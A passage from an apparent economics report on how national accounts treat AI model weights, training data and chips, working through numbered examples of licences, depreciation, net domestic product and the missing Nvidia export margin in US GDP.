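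### Five firms license the same weights

Suppose a lab pays wages of 500 in year 1 to train a set of weights. It then licenses them to five firms for 150 each, 750 in all. The firms' own staff cost 1,000 in total, and households buy the resulting products for 1,750. Nobody buys any other inputs, and the weights and all copies are worthless by the end of year 3.

If the licences last one year, the firms do all their work in year 2. The lab's output that year is 750. Statisticians subtract the same 750 from the firms' output of 1,750, so the firms' value added is 1,000 and GDP is 1,750.

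Suppose the licences last two years. The firms pay the same 750 at the start of year 2 but spread the same work and sales evenly over years 2 and 3. The licences now count as the firms' investment, so statisticians subtract nothing. GDP in year 2 is 1,625, made up of 750 for the licences and 875 for household products. In year 3 it is 875.

| | One-year licences | Two-year licences |
|---|---|---|
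| GDP, year 1 | 500 | 500 |
| GDP, year 2 | 1,750 | 1,625 |
| GDP, year 3 | 0 | 875 |
| Total GDP | 2,250 | 3,000 |
| Total depreciation | 500 | 1,250 |
| Total NDP | 1,750 | 1,750 |

Total GDP is a third higher with two-year licences, although the same people do the same work and households buy the same products.

The OECD's *Handbook on Deriving Capital Measures of Intellectual Property Products* (2010) supports the figures for two-year licences. It treats an original as an asset if its owner expects to use it for more than a year, even if only to make copies. A licence to use a copy for more than a year is a separate product and can also be an asset. Investment in the original doesn't depend on what the licences eventually earn, so the lab's investment would still be 500 even if only two firms bought a licence.

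By the SNA's definition, counting both the original and the copies does not overstate GDP. But under two-year licences, the lab's training wages of 500 enter GDP three times: in the original, in the licences that recover its cost, and in the household products that recover the cost of the licences. Under one-year licences, they enter twice. Subtracting depreciation removes the repeats and brings NDP to 1,750 in both cases, the amount households spent. The handbook says that recording both originals and copies as investment makes net measures more important.

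Statisticians would ideally base the original's value on expected licence sales, which are 750 in this example, but they usually have to use its cost, which is 500. Using 750 instead of 500 would add 250 to both total GDP and total depreciation, so NDP would not change.

### The dispute over copies

At an OECD meeting in 2002, some national accountants objected that recording software licences as investment would count investment twice. Ahmad (2004), in *The Treatment of Originals and Copies in the National Accounts*, describes how the Canberra II Group, an expert group, considered three ways of recording copies. The next table applies each to the two-year licences, assuming that the original is valued at 500 and copies cost nothing to make.

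| How statisticians treat the licence | Total GDP | Total depreciation | Total NDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a new product | 3,000 | 1,250 | 1,750 |
| As a sale of part of the original | 2,250 | 750 | 1,500 |
| As rent for access to the original | 2,250 | 500 | 1,750 |

Treating licences as a sale of the original makes NDP too low. The accounts value the asset at 500 and the lab sells it for 750, so its profit of 250 counts as a gain on an existing asset, not as production. Treating licences as rent works in this example, but a business that uses its own copy of a program for ten years would then have no software asset.

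The group voted strongly in favor of treating copies for use as new products, with two participants dissenting. The software task force that first proposed this had pointed out that producers use fixed assets to make nearly all other fixed assets, so the objection would apply to machines too. Copying software is unusually cheap, but the task force argued that costs such as advertising were likely to be significant and that the size of the cost should not decide what counts as an asset.

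The comparison with machines answers the objection, since machine tools and the machines they make both count as investment. The point about advertising is weaker, because a lab can send a file of weights to a customer for almost nothing, but the argument holds without it. GDP values a product at its price, regardless of how much of that price is profit.

### Annual licences

The one-year limit can treat customers differently even when they behave in the same way. *Follow-up to Originals and Copies* (Ahmad, 2005) compares SAS, a statistics program available only by annual licence, with SPSS, a similar program that customers could buy with a single payment. Many SAS customers intended to keep using the program until it became obsolete. The software task force wanted to count these customers' payments as investment if they had also spent heavily on training staff or on building systems around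 the program.

Critics replied that a customer who meant to stay could negotiate a longer licence or buy a different program. Ahmad answered that small firms have little power to change a supplier's terms, and that customers choose software mainly for reasons other than the licence terms, such as compatibility. The critics' reasoning would also rule out treating any long lease as a purchase, since an airline that leases a plane could have bought one.

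The two later texts differ on one-year licences that renew automatically. The OECD handbook counts licences of a year or less as consumption, while the United Nations draft on digitalisation treats these like longer ones, for practical reasons. Suppose the five firms in the example each pay 75 a year for two years. Under the draft, total GDP is 3,000 if their licences renew automatically and 2,250 if they sign a new contract every January.

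A firm that licenses weights for a year, adapts them to its own documents and rebuilds its software around them has made the kind of commitment the task force had in mind. A firm that buys tokens has no copy of the model and can switch suppliers more easily. Ahmad noted in a 2004 paper that licences of less than a year were not yet significant, but might become so if companies offered "pay per use" software over the internet. As customers move from long licences to metered access, their spending stops counting as investment, and GDP is lower than it would have been for the same use of software.

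### Weights that the owner gives away

Some labs publish their weights for free. According to the United Nations draft on investment, statisticians record no transaction when an owner distributes free copies, but the original remains an asset on the owner's balance sheet if the owner still expects to benefit, for example from publicity. The draft also says that knowledge remains an asset only as long as using it can bring its owner some kind of monopoly profit, and published weights may not meet that condition.

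The OECD handbook avoids the question for practical reasons. It advises against looking for companies that give away originals without expecting any benefit, because "market producers are not generally altruistic". It also counts all government spending on intellectual property meant for production as investment, including originals that the government gives away.

If the lab in the example releases its weights for free and the firms do all their work in year 2, the effect on GDP depends on what the firms charge.

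| | Licences at 150 each | Free weights, same product prices | Free weights, prices fall to the firms' costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's investment, year 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Lab's licence sales, year 2 | 750 | 0 | 0 |
| Firms' value added, year 2 | 1,000 | 1,750 | 1,000 |
| Total GDP | 2,250 | 2,250 | 1,500 |

If product prices stay the same, the 750 that the lab would have earned becomes the firms' profit. Statisticians subtract nothing for the weights, because the firms paid nothing for them. If competition drives prices down, households get the same products for 1,000 instead of 1,750. GDP at current prices is then 750 lower, and inflation-adjusted GDP is unchanged only if the price index captures the price cut.

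The accounts also leave out the saving from sharing. If each firm had trained its own equally good weights for 500, investment would have been 2,500 instead of 500, and GDP would have been higher because the same work was done five times. The free weights may make the firms more productive, but the accounts have no entry for the lab's contribution to that gain.

Open-source software, which anyone can use and modify, raised this problem earlier. The United Nations draft says that statisticians usually already count it when companies, governments or non-profit institutions employ its programmers, because their pay goes into estimates of in-house software. Statisticians miss the work of unpaid volunteers. The same method covers open weights if paid staff train them, so the larger gap is in measuring how the weights are used.

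Free data can also lower the recorded value of data that firms sell. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe public collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, as substitutes that hold down prices in commercial data markets. If a lab replaces a paid licence with such an archive, recorded spending on data falls even though the lab may train on just as much data.

### Models built from other models

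The handbook's rules for software also fit fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model. The recorded value of an upgrade should include only the increase in value, or the cost of making the upgrade, and not the value of the earlier version. If the lab spends 40 on fine-tuning its own weights, investment rises by 40, not 540. A planned and substantial improvement counts as investment, while a minor, unplanned one counts as a running cost.

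A firm that fine-tunes free weights for 40 also records an asset of 40, even if the result can do the same work as a model that cost 540. If the firm first pays 150 for a long licence, statisticians can treat the licence as one asset of 150 and the fine-tuning as another of 40. If it bought the licence only to build it into a new model, statisticians following the handbook would treat the 150 as an input and value the new model at 190. Both methods give total investment of 190. Recording the licence as an asset of 150 and also including it in a model worth 190 would wrongly count it twice, giving a total of 340.

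In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of another model. Suppose a developer spends 20 on tokens from a lab whose model cost 500, and 80 on computing and staff to train its own. Statisticians count the 20 as the lab's output and the developer's intermediate consumption. They value the new model at 100, the sum of the developer's costs. That figure includes only the part of the 500 that the lab recovers through the price of the tokens.

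This misses the benefit that the developer gets without paying for it. The draft on investment discusses a similar case, in which one company's breakthrough drug leads competitors to develop drugs of the same type. Such spillovers stay out of the accounts unless they have a measurable monetary effect on one of the parties. In Romer's model, too, a manufacturer has to pay to use a design to make a machine, but other researchers can learn from the design for free. If competitors with distilled models take the lab's customers, the loss may appear as a faster fall in the value of the lab's weights, but the accounts will not show a transfer from the lab to its competitors.

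Synthetic data, meaning examples that a model generates for use in training, do not clearly meet the SNA's definition of data, which requires that somebody observed something. An invented conversation does not record an event, though one could argue that the generating model's responses can themselves be observed. Statisticians could treat the cost of synthetic data like that of other training data, including it in the value of the trained model only if the lab cannot reuse the dataset.

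As with trained models, estimates based on wages could miss much of this spending, because most of it may be on computing. Surveys of labs could capture it, but statisticians would have to check that the labs did not also report the same computing as part of the cost of training.

### A lab's use of its own model

A lab that uses its own model to write code or run experiments is not selling that use, so there is no transaction to record. The work can still enter GDP if it helps the lab make an asset. Suppose a lab spends 300 on rented computing and 100 on wages to train its next model, and the computing includes what it needs to run its existing model as an assistant. The existing model loses 250 of its value that year, and half of its use is internal. Under the OECD handbook, the new model's cost should include the cost of using the old one, which here is half of the 250, or 125. Leaving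 out a return on capital, the new model is valued at 300 + 100 + 125 = 525.

The charge of 125 is not strictly double counting, because it covers only the part of the old model that the lab used up in making the new one. Including the old model's full original cost of 500 would be an error, and the handbook excludes the purchase cost of assets for this reason. Subtracting the 125 of depreciation leaves 400 for the year's production of the new model, which equals the spending on wages and computing.

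Valuing the new model by its costs understates what the old model contributes as an assistant. Suppose the old model takes over half of the engineers' work, which cuts wages from 100 to 50 and adds 10 in computing costs. The lab gets the same new weights, but their recorded value falls from 525 to 485. The accounts may therefore show less investment as the lab's own AI improves its research more. A competitor that buys the same help by the token pays the seller's full price, so its new model could be recorded as a larger investment.

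The handbook describes a general version of this problem. When statisticians have no market price for an asset, they may adjust for inflation using input prices, which tends to miss improvements in productivity. The handbook recommends estimating a price index for the output where possible, for example by assuming the same productivity growth as a similar activity that sells its products. Finding a comparable activity for AI research would be difficult, because AI research may be improving much faster than the industries statisticians would compare it with.

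### Whether the rules for films and software are enough

Those who think the existing rules suffice can point out that inputs that can be copied without limit existed before AI. According to the OECD handbook, intellectual property products are typically unique, are often made for the producer's own use, do not wear out, and cost very little to copy. The same film can play in a thousand cinemas at once, and the same program can run in a million offices. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts likewise concluded that AI systems can follow the rules for software, with a few changes such as treating training data separately.

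This reply is right about double counting. The rules classify each payment as buying an original, a copy or a service, and if statisticians follow them, they will not count any payment twice. Weights do not need a new kind of accounting just because many firms use them at once. But the reply is weaker on valuation. Films and packaged software usually earn money from tickets or copies, so statisticians can observe what users pay. Open weights earn nothing directly, a lab's internal use of its weights has no price, and models are used to make other models much more often than films are used to make other films.

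Even the rules for artistic originals contain two methods. The handbook values films and television programmes by their production costs, but music and books by the royalties they earn, using the formula

value of new originals = this year's royalties × (1 + growth rate of royalties − interest rate).

The royalty method would base the value of weights on what licensees pay. Suppose an AI industry earns 750 from licences this year and the interest rate is 5 percent. If licence income is growing by 40 percent a year, the formula values the year's new originals at about 1,010. If it is growing by 145 percent, which is Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of AI output growth in 2025, the value is 1,800. Germany's statistical office derived the formula from the early history of post-war royalties, and it is unlikely to hold for an industry growing this fast. The method would also value weights at zero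 if a lab publishes them for free or uses them only itself, so statisticians would still need cost estimates for those.

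## How long datasets and models last, and why gross and net output differ

When five firms licensed the same weights, extending their licences from one year to two raised total GDP by a third. The model's own lifespan affects GDP in the same way, because an asset counts as investment only if it is used for more than a year.

### The one-year test

Suppose the lab that spent 400 on training a model sells households access to it for a total of 500 and has no other costs. The next table shows the totals over the model's whole life for a model that lasts ten months and one that lasts fourteen months, both earning 500.

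| | Model lasts ten months | Model lasts fourteen months |
|---|---|---|
| Household purchases | 500 | 500 |
| Investment in the model | 0 | 400 |
| Total GDP | 500 | 900 |
| Total depreciation | 0 | 400 |
| Total NDP | 500 | 500 |

Using the model for four more months raises GDP by 400, the model's full cost, although nobody does more work or buys more. NDP is 500 in both cases.

The Eurostat-IMF task team notes that statisticians usually classify products as investment or running costs by type, not by how long each one lasts. They count a car that a business buys entirely as investment and a pencil entirely as a running cost, even though some cars don't last a year and some pencils do. Since the 2025 SNA classifies AI as software, a trained model will normally count as investment, even if its owner replaces it within a year.

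Korinek and McKelvey count about $110 billion of training as investment in their AI GDP of $251 billion for 2025. If they had assumed that models last less than a year, the total would have been $141 billion.

### Depreciation as delayed netting out

GDP counts an asset when a firm builds it and again through the price of later products, as it did with the app maker's machine. Santiago Calderón calls this "dual production" because the accounts treat making the asset as additional output. Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner (2026) describe the later stage for data, which, like machines, provide a service to every industry that uses them. Subtracting depreciation removes the repeated cost as the asset loses value.

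The lab that built a dataset for 100 shows how this works with two layers of assets. If the dataset lasts five years, it loses 20 of its value in the year of training, which raises the model's recorded value from 400 to 420. Gross investment is 100 + 420 = 520, which is 20 more than the lab spent. Subtracting the dataset's depreciation gives 500. (A full calculation would also include a return on the capital tied up in the dataset.)

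If the lab trains one such model every year for five years, gross investment adds up to 100 + 5 × 420 = 2,200. This is 100 more than the lab spent, because the models' value includes the dataset's depreciation. The five models then lose their combined value of 2,100 as the lab sells access to them. Once all the assets are worthless, GDP has included the dataset's cost three times, in the dataset, in the models and in the price of access. Total depreciation is 2,200, so NDP equals what customers paid for access. Subtracting all the lab's spending as inputs would give the same total.

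The difference is in the timing. If a firm spreads an asset's cost evenly over a life of L years, starting in the year it buys the asset, and its investment grows at a rate of g a year, then

depreciation ÷ investment = [1 + 1/(1 + g) + … + 1/(1 + g)^(L − 1)] ÷ L.

The next table shows the portion of each year's investment that depreciation offsets when prices are constant. The middle growth rate is Santiago Calderón's estimate for American investment in data, and the highest is Korinek and McKelvey's estimate for AI GDP.

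| Life of the asset | No growth | 4.5% a year | 145% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 100% | 98% | 70% |
| 3 years | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| 5 years | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| 7 years | 100% | 88% | 24% |

In an industry that has stopped growing, NDP gives the same answer as netting out. In an industry that grows as fast as AI, two thirds of a year's spending on five-year assets is still in NDP at the end of that year, and statisticians will subtract it as depreciation in later years. The assumed life of an asset also matters much more when production grows quickly. Lengthening it from three years to seven changes the depreciation offset by 8 percentage points for data, but by 28 points for assets whose production grows as fast as AI GDP.

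### How long data last

By default, the handbook counts all the data that firms make for themselves as investment and sets its average life at five years. In preliminary national estimates, Australia assumed three years, the United States five and Canada seven. Germany's statistical office tested several lives and patterns of depreciation, found that the choice of life had by far the largest effect on the results, and so asked for an agreed default.

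Most data may not last that long. The task team sees a long-term shift from stable records, such as lists of names, towards information that firms use quickly and only once. But it also points out that storage has become very cheap and that generative AI has encouraged firms to keep data for reuse. Some countries have tried to subtract the short-lived portion, but they consider their adjustments arbitrary because businesses have not reported how much data they use up within a year.

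The United Nations draft on digitalisation gives behavioural data for targeted advertising as an example of data with a short life. If statisticians cannot separate out the cost of such data to treat it as an input, they may count all data costs as investment and assume a shorter average life to reflect the mix of short-lived and longer-lived data. The task team also mentions counting all the costs as investment and then retiring a large part within the first year.

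Suppose a firm spends 100 on data. It uses up half within the year, and the other half lasts five years. The table shows how much each method adds to first-year output, compared with not counting data as an asset.

| Treatment | Added to GDP | Depreciation | Added to NDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived half as an input | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| All as investment, short-lived half retired in the first year | 100 | 60 | 40 |
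| All as investment with a five-year life | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Retiring the short-lived half early corrects NDP but leaves GDP 50 too high. The United Nations draft acknowledges that capitalizing short-lived data overstates gross value added, but accepts this overstatement in order to record the stock of data more fully.

The best evidence on how long data last comes from Japan, where government researchers surveyed people about the data they produce at work. The average life was 3.63 years for all data, and 7.05 years for data that respondents expected their organisation to use for more than a year. If both averages weight the data in the same way, between 49 and 57 percent of all data must last less than a year. When asked how long their organisation used most of the data they produced, 36 percent of respondents chose one to three years and 13.5 percent chose fifteen years or more. The task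 team warns that employees may know little about what happens to data after they produce them.

This evidence does not justify halving the American estimate of $875 billion, because Santiago Calderón had already tried to remove short-lived data. He gave little or no weight to occupations that mainly produce records that are useful only briefly, such as transport workers' inventories, and treated medical tests cautiously for the same reason.

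He assumes that data lose a third of their remaining value each year, which leaves about 13 percent after five years. He estimates that depreciation of data came to 2.54 percent of American GDP in 2024. That is roughly $760 billion, or almost nine tenths of the year's investment in data. Counting data as an asset therefore raises GDP by nearly 3 percent but NDP by well under 1 percent.

### How long models last

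The United Nations draft treats some AI as unusually durable. Most fixed assets perform worse or become outdated as they age, but a program that learns while in use may improve. Statisticians do not record this learning as investment because it probably costs little, but they may lower the program's depreciation rate. The draft says that a long life is appropriate because learning can extend an asset's life "costlessly".

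That reasoning suits a program that keeps adjusting its recommendations to what shoppers click on, but not most large language models, whose weights stay fixed while people use them. These models improve when the lab pays for more training, and the accounts already record planned and substantial upgrades as new investment.

Recent experience also suggests that models have short lives. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its developer interface that July. Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus to developers from March 2024 until January 2026. If a model's useful life ended at withdrawal, the one-year test would count the cost of GPT-4.5 as an input and the cost of Claude 3 Opus as an investment. But a lab can keep using a withdrawn model internally, for example to generate training data, so the model may remain useful after that date.

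Price data give another way to estimate a model's life. In their price index for training, Korinek and McKelvey assume that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two thirds a year. At that rate, matching a model that cost 400 would cost a competitor about 133 one year later and about 44 after two years. If a model is worth no more than the cost of replacing it, it loses about two thirds of its value in the first year.

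Santiago Calderón calculates the depreciation rate for data by dividing 1.65 by the service life, so a life of five years gives a rate of one third. By the same formula, a rate of two thirds implies a life of two and a half years. Korinek and McKelvey's price index for inference falls by 94 percent a year, which suggests an even shorter life. At that rate, a lab that always had to match the price of the cheapest equivalent model would earn 6 cents next year on work that earned a dollar this year. Many customers do not switch that readily, so two and a half years seems a more reasonable guess than one. Either way, there is little support for giving these models a longer life than other software.

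Statisticians also have to decide where to record the loss. If they treat it as ageing, it counts as depreciation and lowers NDP. If they use a price index that falls as training gets cheaper, the index lowers the value of both old and new models. They then record the loss as a change in the price of an existing asset, which does not affect NDP. Applying the full decline both ways would count the same loss twice.

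### How long chips last

AI chips count as investment because they last more than a year, but estimates of their useful lives differ by a factor of two or more. According to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*, the largest cloud companies generally spread the cost of their Nvidia chips over five or six years, while the investor Michael Burry argued that the chips would be obsolete in two or three. Burry estimated that using the longer lives would understate the industry's depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

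Several analysts agree with Burry that the official lives are too long. Fortune (2026) reports a calculation by the analyst Brightman for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 earned a profit of $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137 percent, but by the fourth year it lost more than $4,400. Brightman concludes that AI hardware loses its value over about three years. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites heat, electrical stress and the speed of newer chips as limits on how long chips last. Nvidia's GB200 runs inference four to five times as fast as the H100, which can make a three-year-old chip uneconomic while it still works.

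An old chip is worth running only while its output sells for more than it costs to power and cool the chip. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that if buyers wanted older chips, rental prices would be high enough to justify their owners' investment. Those prices are hard to observe, but the available evidence does not support the industry's assumptions about chip lifespans.

SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) argues that AI chips, like ordinary processors before them, will stay useful for much longer than critics claim. Companies have revised their estimates of server life in both directions. Amazon raised its estimate from three years to four in 2020. It later cut the estimate for some servers from six years to five, starting in January 2025, because of the pace of technological development, according to a filing quoted in Clapham's *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (2025).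 The cloud company DigitalOcean went from five years to six, according to a table of company disclosures compiled by Hudson Labs.

Blockworks also reports an estimate by the analyst Azeem Azhar that AI computing earned $25 billion worldwide, excluding China, in the first quarter of 2026, when the industry recorded $21 billion of depreciation. Blockworks suggests that even Amazon's cut may therefore have been too cautious. But the comparison cannot settle how long chips last, because the depreciation figure already depends on the long lives that critics dispute. If nearly all the chips were under three years old, cutting their accounting life from about five and a half years to three would raise the quarterly charge to about $38 billion, well above revenue.

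The dispute matters less for national accounts than for company profits, because statisticians estimate depreciation with the perpetual inventory method instead of copying it from company reports. This method adds up past investment, removes assets as they reach an assumed retirement age, and reduces the value of those still in use. Amazon's decision did not in itself change American NDP, but a change in the asset lives that statisticians assume would.

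Chip life can also affect GDP when a lab trains models on chips that it owns. Suppose the chips cost 900, wages are 100 a year and there are no other costs. If the chips last six years, they depreciate by 150 a year and statisticians value the year's model at its cost of 250. If they last three years, they depreciate by 300 a year and the model is valued at 400. The shorter life raises GDP by 150, although the lab has made the same model. Depreciation also rises by 150, so the lab adds 100 to NDP either way.

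### AI GDP after depreciation

Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP leaves out depreciation, and an illustrative estimate shows how much this could matter for the $251 billion in 2025.

For chips, the estimate depends on the share of compute spending that goes to replacing them. Azhar's figures for early 2026 put this share at 84 percent, or about $184 billion of the $219 billion that Korinek and McKelvey estimate for 2025. Because Azhar's figures cover a different period and most of the world, the table also shows an assumed lower share of 50 percent. For models, the estimate spreads Korinek and McKelvey's training costs evenly over the year of training and the years that follow. These costs were $18 billion in 2023, $45 billion in 2024 and $110 billion in 2025.

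| Life of a model | Depreciation of models in 2025 | Net AI GDP, chips at 50% of compute | Net AI GDP, chips at 84% of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $110 billion | $32 billion | −$43 billion |
| 2 years | $77 billion | $64 billion | −$11 billion |
| 3 years | $58 billion | $83 billion | $9 billion |

Even the mildest combination removes two thirds of AI GDP, whereas depreciation typically removes 10 to 25 percent of a whole country's GDP. The negative results do not mean that AI services were worthless, because the estimate values compute at the lowest contract rates and assumes a markup for services. If the rates are too low or the markup is too small, the estimate of net output is too low. With three-year lives for chips, the same method would put chip depreciation alone at nearly $340 billion, far more than the $219 billion of compute spending. Either chips last longer than three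 years, or their owners were renting them out at a loss.

The estimate is too rough to establish whether the AI sector's net output was positive, but it shows that most of the measured activity went into replacing chips and models that were losing value. The $251 billion figure alone does not reveal this.

### Why GDP is still the headline figure

The 2025 SNA gives net measures more weight than earlier editions did. ISWGNA (2024), a report by the working group that maintains the standard, names inflation-adjusted NDP growth as the conceptually preferred measure of economic growth, for use alongside GDP growth. In an example from the United Nations draft on communicating the accounts, GDP is 1,854, depreciation is 222, the depletion of natural resources is 14 and NDP is 1,618. Showing the deductions separately lets readers leave out either one.

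An endorsed United Nations guidance note links this change to the 2009 report on measuring living standards by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, which recommended giving net measures more prominence. The reasoning applies strongly to AI. A country that spends 400 every year replacing a model gets no richer from the replacement, but GDP includes the 400 each time.

Short-lived assets already make up a growing share of the depreciation that statisticians subtract. In the United States, depreciation of private intellectual property products, which include software and research, rose from $944 billion in 2020 to $1,325 billion in 2024, according to FRED's *Private domestic investment*. That series follows older accounting rules, so it does not yet include data that firms make for their own use.

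Countries have been slow to switch their headline measures from gross to net. India publishes net domestic product (NDP) but has never used it as its main measure of growth, according to a KNN India article on the possible effects of the new standard. In the financial year ending March 2025, India's depreciation was nearly 37 trillion rupees, about 11 percent of GDP.

Part of the reason is practical. The United Nations draft says that net figures are harder to compare across countries because depreciation is hard to measure, and that their quality and timeliness need to improve. If Australia and Canada kept their early assumptions that data lasts three and seven years, respectively, the same spending on data would give them different NDPs. For assets like AI models, where investment is growing very fast, the two assumptions would produce a gap of more than a quarter of each year's spending.

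GDP and NDP are also sensitive to different errors. Whether a model passes the one-year test can change GDP by the model's whole cost without changing total NDP over the model's life. Misjudging whether a model lasts two years or five distorts NDP for as long as investment keeps growing, but it does not affect GDP unless the model helps to build other assets.

GDP also serves a purpose that NDP does not. A central bank that wants to know how many people and machines are at work this year needs to count the engineers and computing that went into a model, even if the lab replaces the model within two years. Subtracting depreciation would remove some of that production from the count. A finance ministry that wants to know how much the country can consume without running down its assets should subtract depreciation. The difference between GDP and NDP is unusually large for AI.

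## Chips and imports: when an input is subtracted but never added

Statisticians subtract imported hardware when they calculate GDP, and worn-out chips and models only when they turn GDP into NDP. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, finds that AI-related products made up 23 percent of American imports in 2025. Imports of these products had grown 73 percent since 2023, while all other imports had grown 3 percent. Some analysts think part of what statisticians subtract as imports is American production that they never added.

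### Why statisticians subtract imports

Suppose an American cloud firm buys a server from a Mexican manufacturer for 50. Investment and imports both rise by 50, so GDP stays the same, which is right because nobody in the United States made the server. Subtracting the import only cancels the amount added to investment. The purchase does not reduce American production, although news reports often call imports a drag on growth.

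Now suppose an American factory makes a part worth 30 and exports it to the Mexican manufacturer, who builds it into the server. GDP rises by 50 + 30 − 50 = 30, the value of the factory's work. The import price of 50 includes the American part, so statisticians subtract 30 of American production when they subtract the import. GDP is still correct as long as they have added the same 30 as an export. If they miss the export, measured GDP does not rise.

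### The Nvidia gap

In *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), the research group Epoch AI argues that statisticians miss this kind of export when Nvidia sells its chips. Nvidia designs AI chips in the United States but owns no chip factories. Contractors such as TSMC in Taiwan make the chips, and Nvidia sells them while they are still abroad to foreign companies that build servers. Those companies sell the servers to American data centres.

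In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays its contractors $10,000 for a chip and sells it for $40,000, and a data centre then buys it inside a server for $50,000. Nvidia adds $30,000 of that value and the foreign firms add the other $20,000. The prices are hypothetical, but they imply a gross margin of 75 percent for Nvidia, the figure that CCIA, a technology trade association, gives for the company's 2025 financial year.

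| | What statisticians should record | What they do record |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports (Nvidia's contribution) | +$30,000 | 0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on US GDP | +$30,000 | 0 |

The mistake is in the exports row. If the server went to a French data centre instead, there would be no American import to subtract. US GDP should still rise by $30,000, but statisticians would still record none of it.

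Statisticians do count Nvidia's spending on chip design as investment in research and development, but they miss the income that the designs earn. It is as if they had counted the 500 that a lab spent on training its weights but not the 750 that it earned from licences. NDP is affected even more, because statisticians also subtract the depreciation of the designs. Over a design's whole life, its cost is added to NDP as investment and subtracted as depreciation, so the design work adds nothing to NDP.

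Many American companies outsource manufacturing without causing this problem. Apple pays Foxconn to make an iPhone abroad and sells it in the United States at a markup. The import price is only what Foxconn charged, so the markup stays in GDP. When Apple sells iPhones in other countries, it usually does so through a foreign affiliate, which sends the markup back as a payment for intellectual property that statisticians record as an export. The problem arises only when an American firm has a product made abroad, sells it there after transforming it, and gets no separate payment for its intellectual property.

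Epoch AI looked for Nvidia's contribution in every category of trade where it might plausibly appear:

- Figures for goods exports come from customs records, and the chips do not leave the United States.
- Exports of intellectual property depend on a foreign buyer paying for it, but TSMC pays nothing for Nvidia's designs. The money goes the other way.
- Exports of services exclude the sales because a chip is a good.
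- Merchanting, the category for goods that a firm buys and resells abroad, covers only goods in unchanged condition. Nvidia buys bare pieces of silicon, which contractors then test and package.

Taiwan's statisticians do not count Nvidia's margin either, because they follow the ownership of goods and include only what Nvidia pays to Taiwanese firms. The $30,000 is therefore missing from every country's GDP.

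BEA told Epoch AI that sales of this kind are hard to observe. American customs forms do not cover goods that never cross the border, and BEA has no other source for what contractors buy from foreign suppliers or ship on to third countries.

### How much growth is missing

Epoch AI estimates that the omission lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. Official growth was 1.5 percent in the last quarter before its report. The estimate's proxy is the part of Nvidia's operating profit that the company books in the United States. That profit averaged about $30 billion a quarter in 2025, or roughly 0.4 percent of GDP over the year.

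The error in GDP growth depends on how fast the missing amount rises, not on how large it is. If Nvidia's profit stayed at $120 billion a year, GDP would be too low by that amount every year, but its growth rate would be right. To take 0.3 percentage points off growth, the missing amount would have to rise by more than $90 billion a year.

The proxy could be wrong in either direction. Some chips may enter the United States at cost, in which case statisticians do not subtract Nvidia's margin. But operating profit leaves out what Nvidia spends in the United States on coordinating production and shipping, which is also American production. If part of the profit growth came from charging more for the same chip, the dollar figures also overstate the loss to inflation-adjusted growth.

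Epoch AI also projects that if Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially at their recent rate, GDP growth would be understated by 1.78 percentage points in the last quarter of 2028. With GDP at about $35 trillion, the missing profits would have to rise by more than $600 billion a year. Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that annualized US spending on AI hardware and intellectual property will rise from more than $900 billion at the end of 2026 to $1.4 trillion a year later. Nvidia also sells to the rest of the world, but its American profits alone would have to grow by more each year than Goldman expects all US spending on AI to grow in 2027. The projection shows what would follow if the trend continued, but it is a poor forecast.

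### The income side

The income measure of GDP, which BEA publishes as gross domestic income (GDI), includes the missing value. Nvidia's wages and profits are American incomes, and they appear in payroll and tax records wherever the chips are sold. In principle, the missing export would show up as a gap between GDI and GDP. Double counting a lab's own dataset creates no such gap, because it raises all three measures of GDP equally.

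Including Nvidia's profits should make GDI higher than GDP, which leaves them out, but in practice other errors hide this gap. GDI was 0.9 percent lower than GDP in the first quarter of 2026. One reason is that Americans underreport their income to the tax authorities, which BEA can only partly correct for. Adding Nvidia's profits to GDP would widen the difference, so comparing the two measures can neither confirm nor refute Epoch AI's estimate. BEA also publishes the average of the two, which would include half of the amount missing from GDP.

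The gap seems to be concentrated in semiconductors. Including the five largest American chip designers barely changes Epoch AI's result. Epoch AI also had an AI agent go through BEA's 414 detailed industries, and the agent estimated the gap at $140 billion for semiconductors and about $4 billion for everything else. Epoch AI spot-checked the agent's answers but does not consider the $4 billion figure reliable.

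### Goldman Sachs's missing $115 billion

A year earlier, Goldman had found a different gap. *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Goldman's economists started with a $400 billion rise in the revenue of American companies that provide AI infrastructure. They subtracted price increases, foreign sales of equipment produced abroad, and imported inputs, which left $160 billion of added activity since 2022, or 0.7 percent of GDP. They estimated that official figures included only $45 billion of it.

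Business Insider's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP* quotes the explanation that BEA treats semiconductors as intermediate inputs, which count toward GDP only when somebody sells the final product that contains them.

For most AI chips, this treatment is correct and leaves nothing out. Suppose an American server maker buys a chip for 40 from an American factory and sells the server to a data centre for 50. Statisticians subtract the 40 from the server maker's output, but because the server lasts more than a year, its full price of 50, including the chip, counts as investment. Counting the chip as investment too would bring the total to 90. The official figures follow this rule. Carpinelli and colleagues note that BEA's category for computers and peripheral equipment includes servers and the AI chips inside them, and *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note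 by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), describes it the same way.

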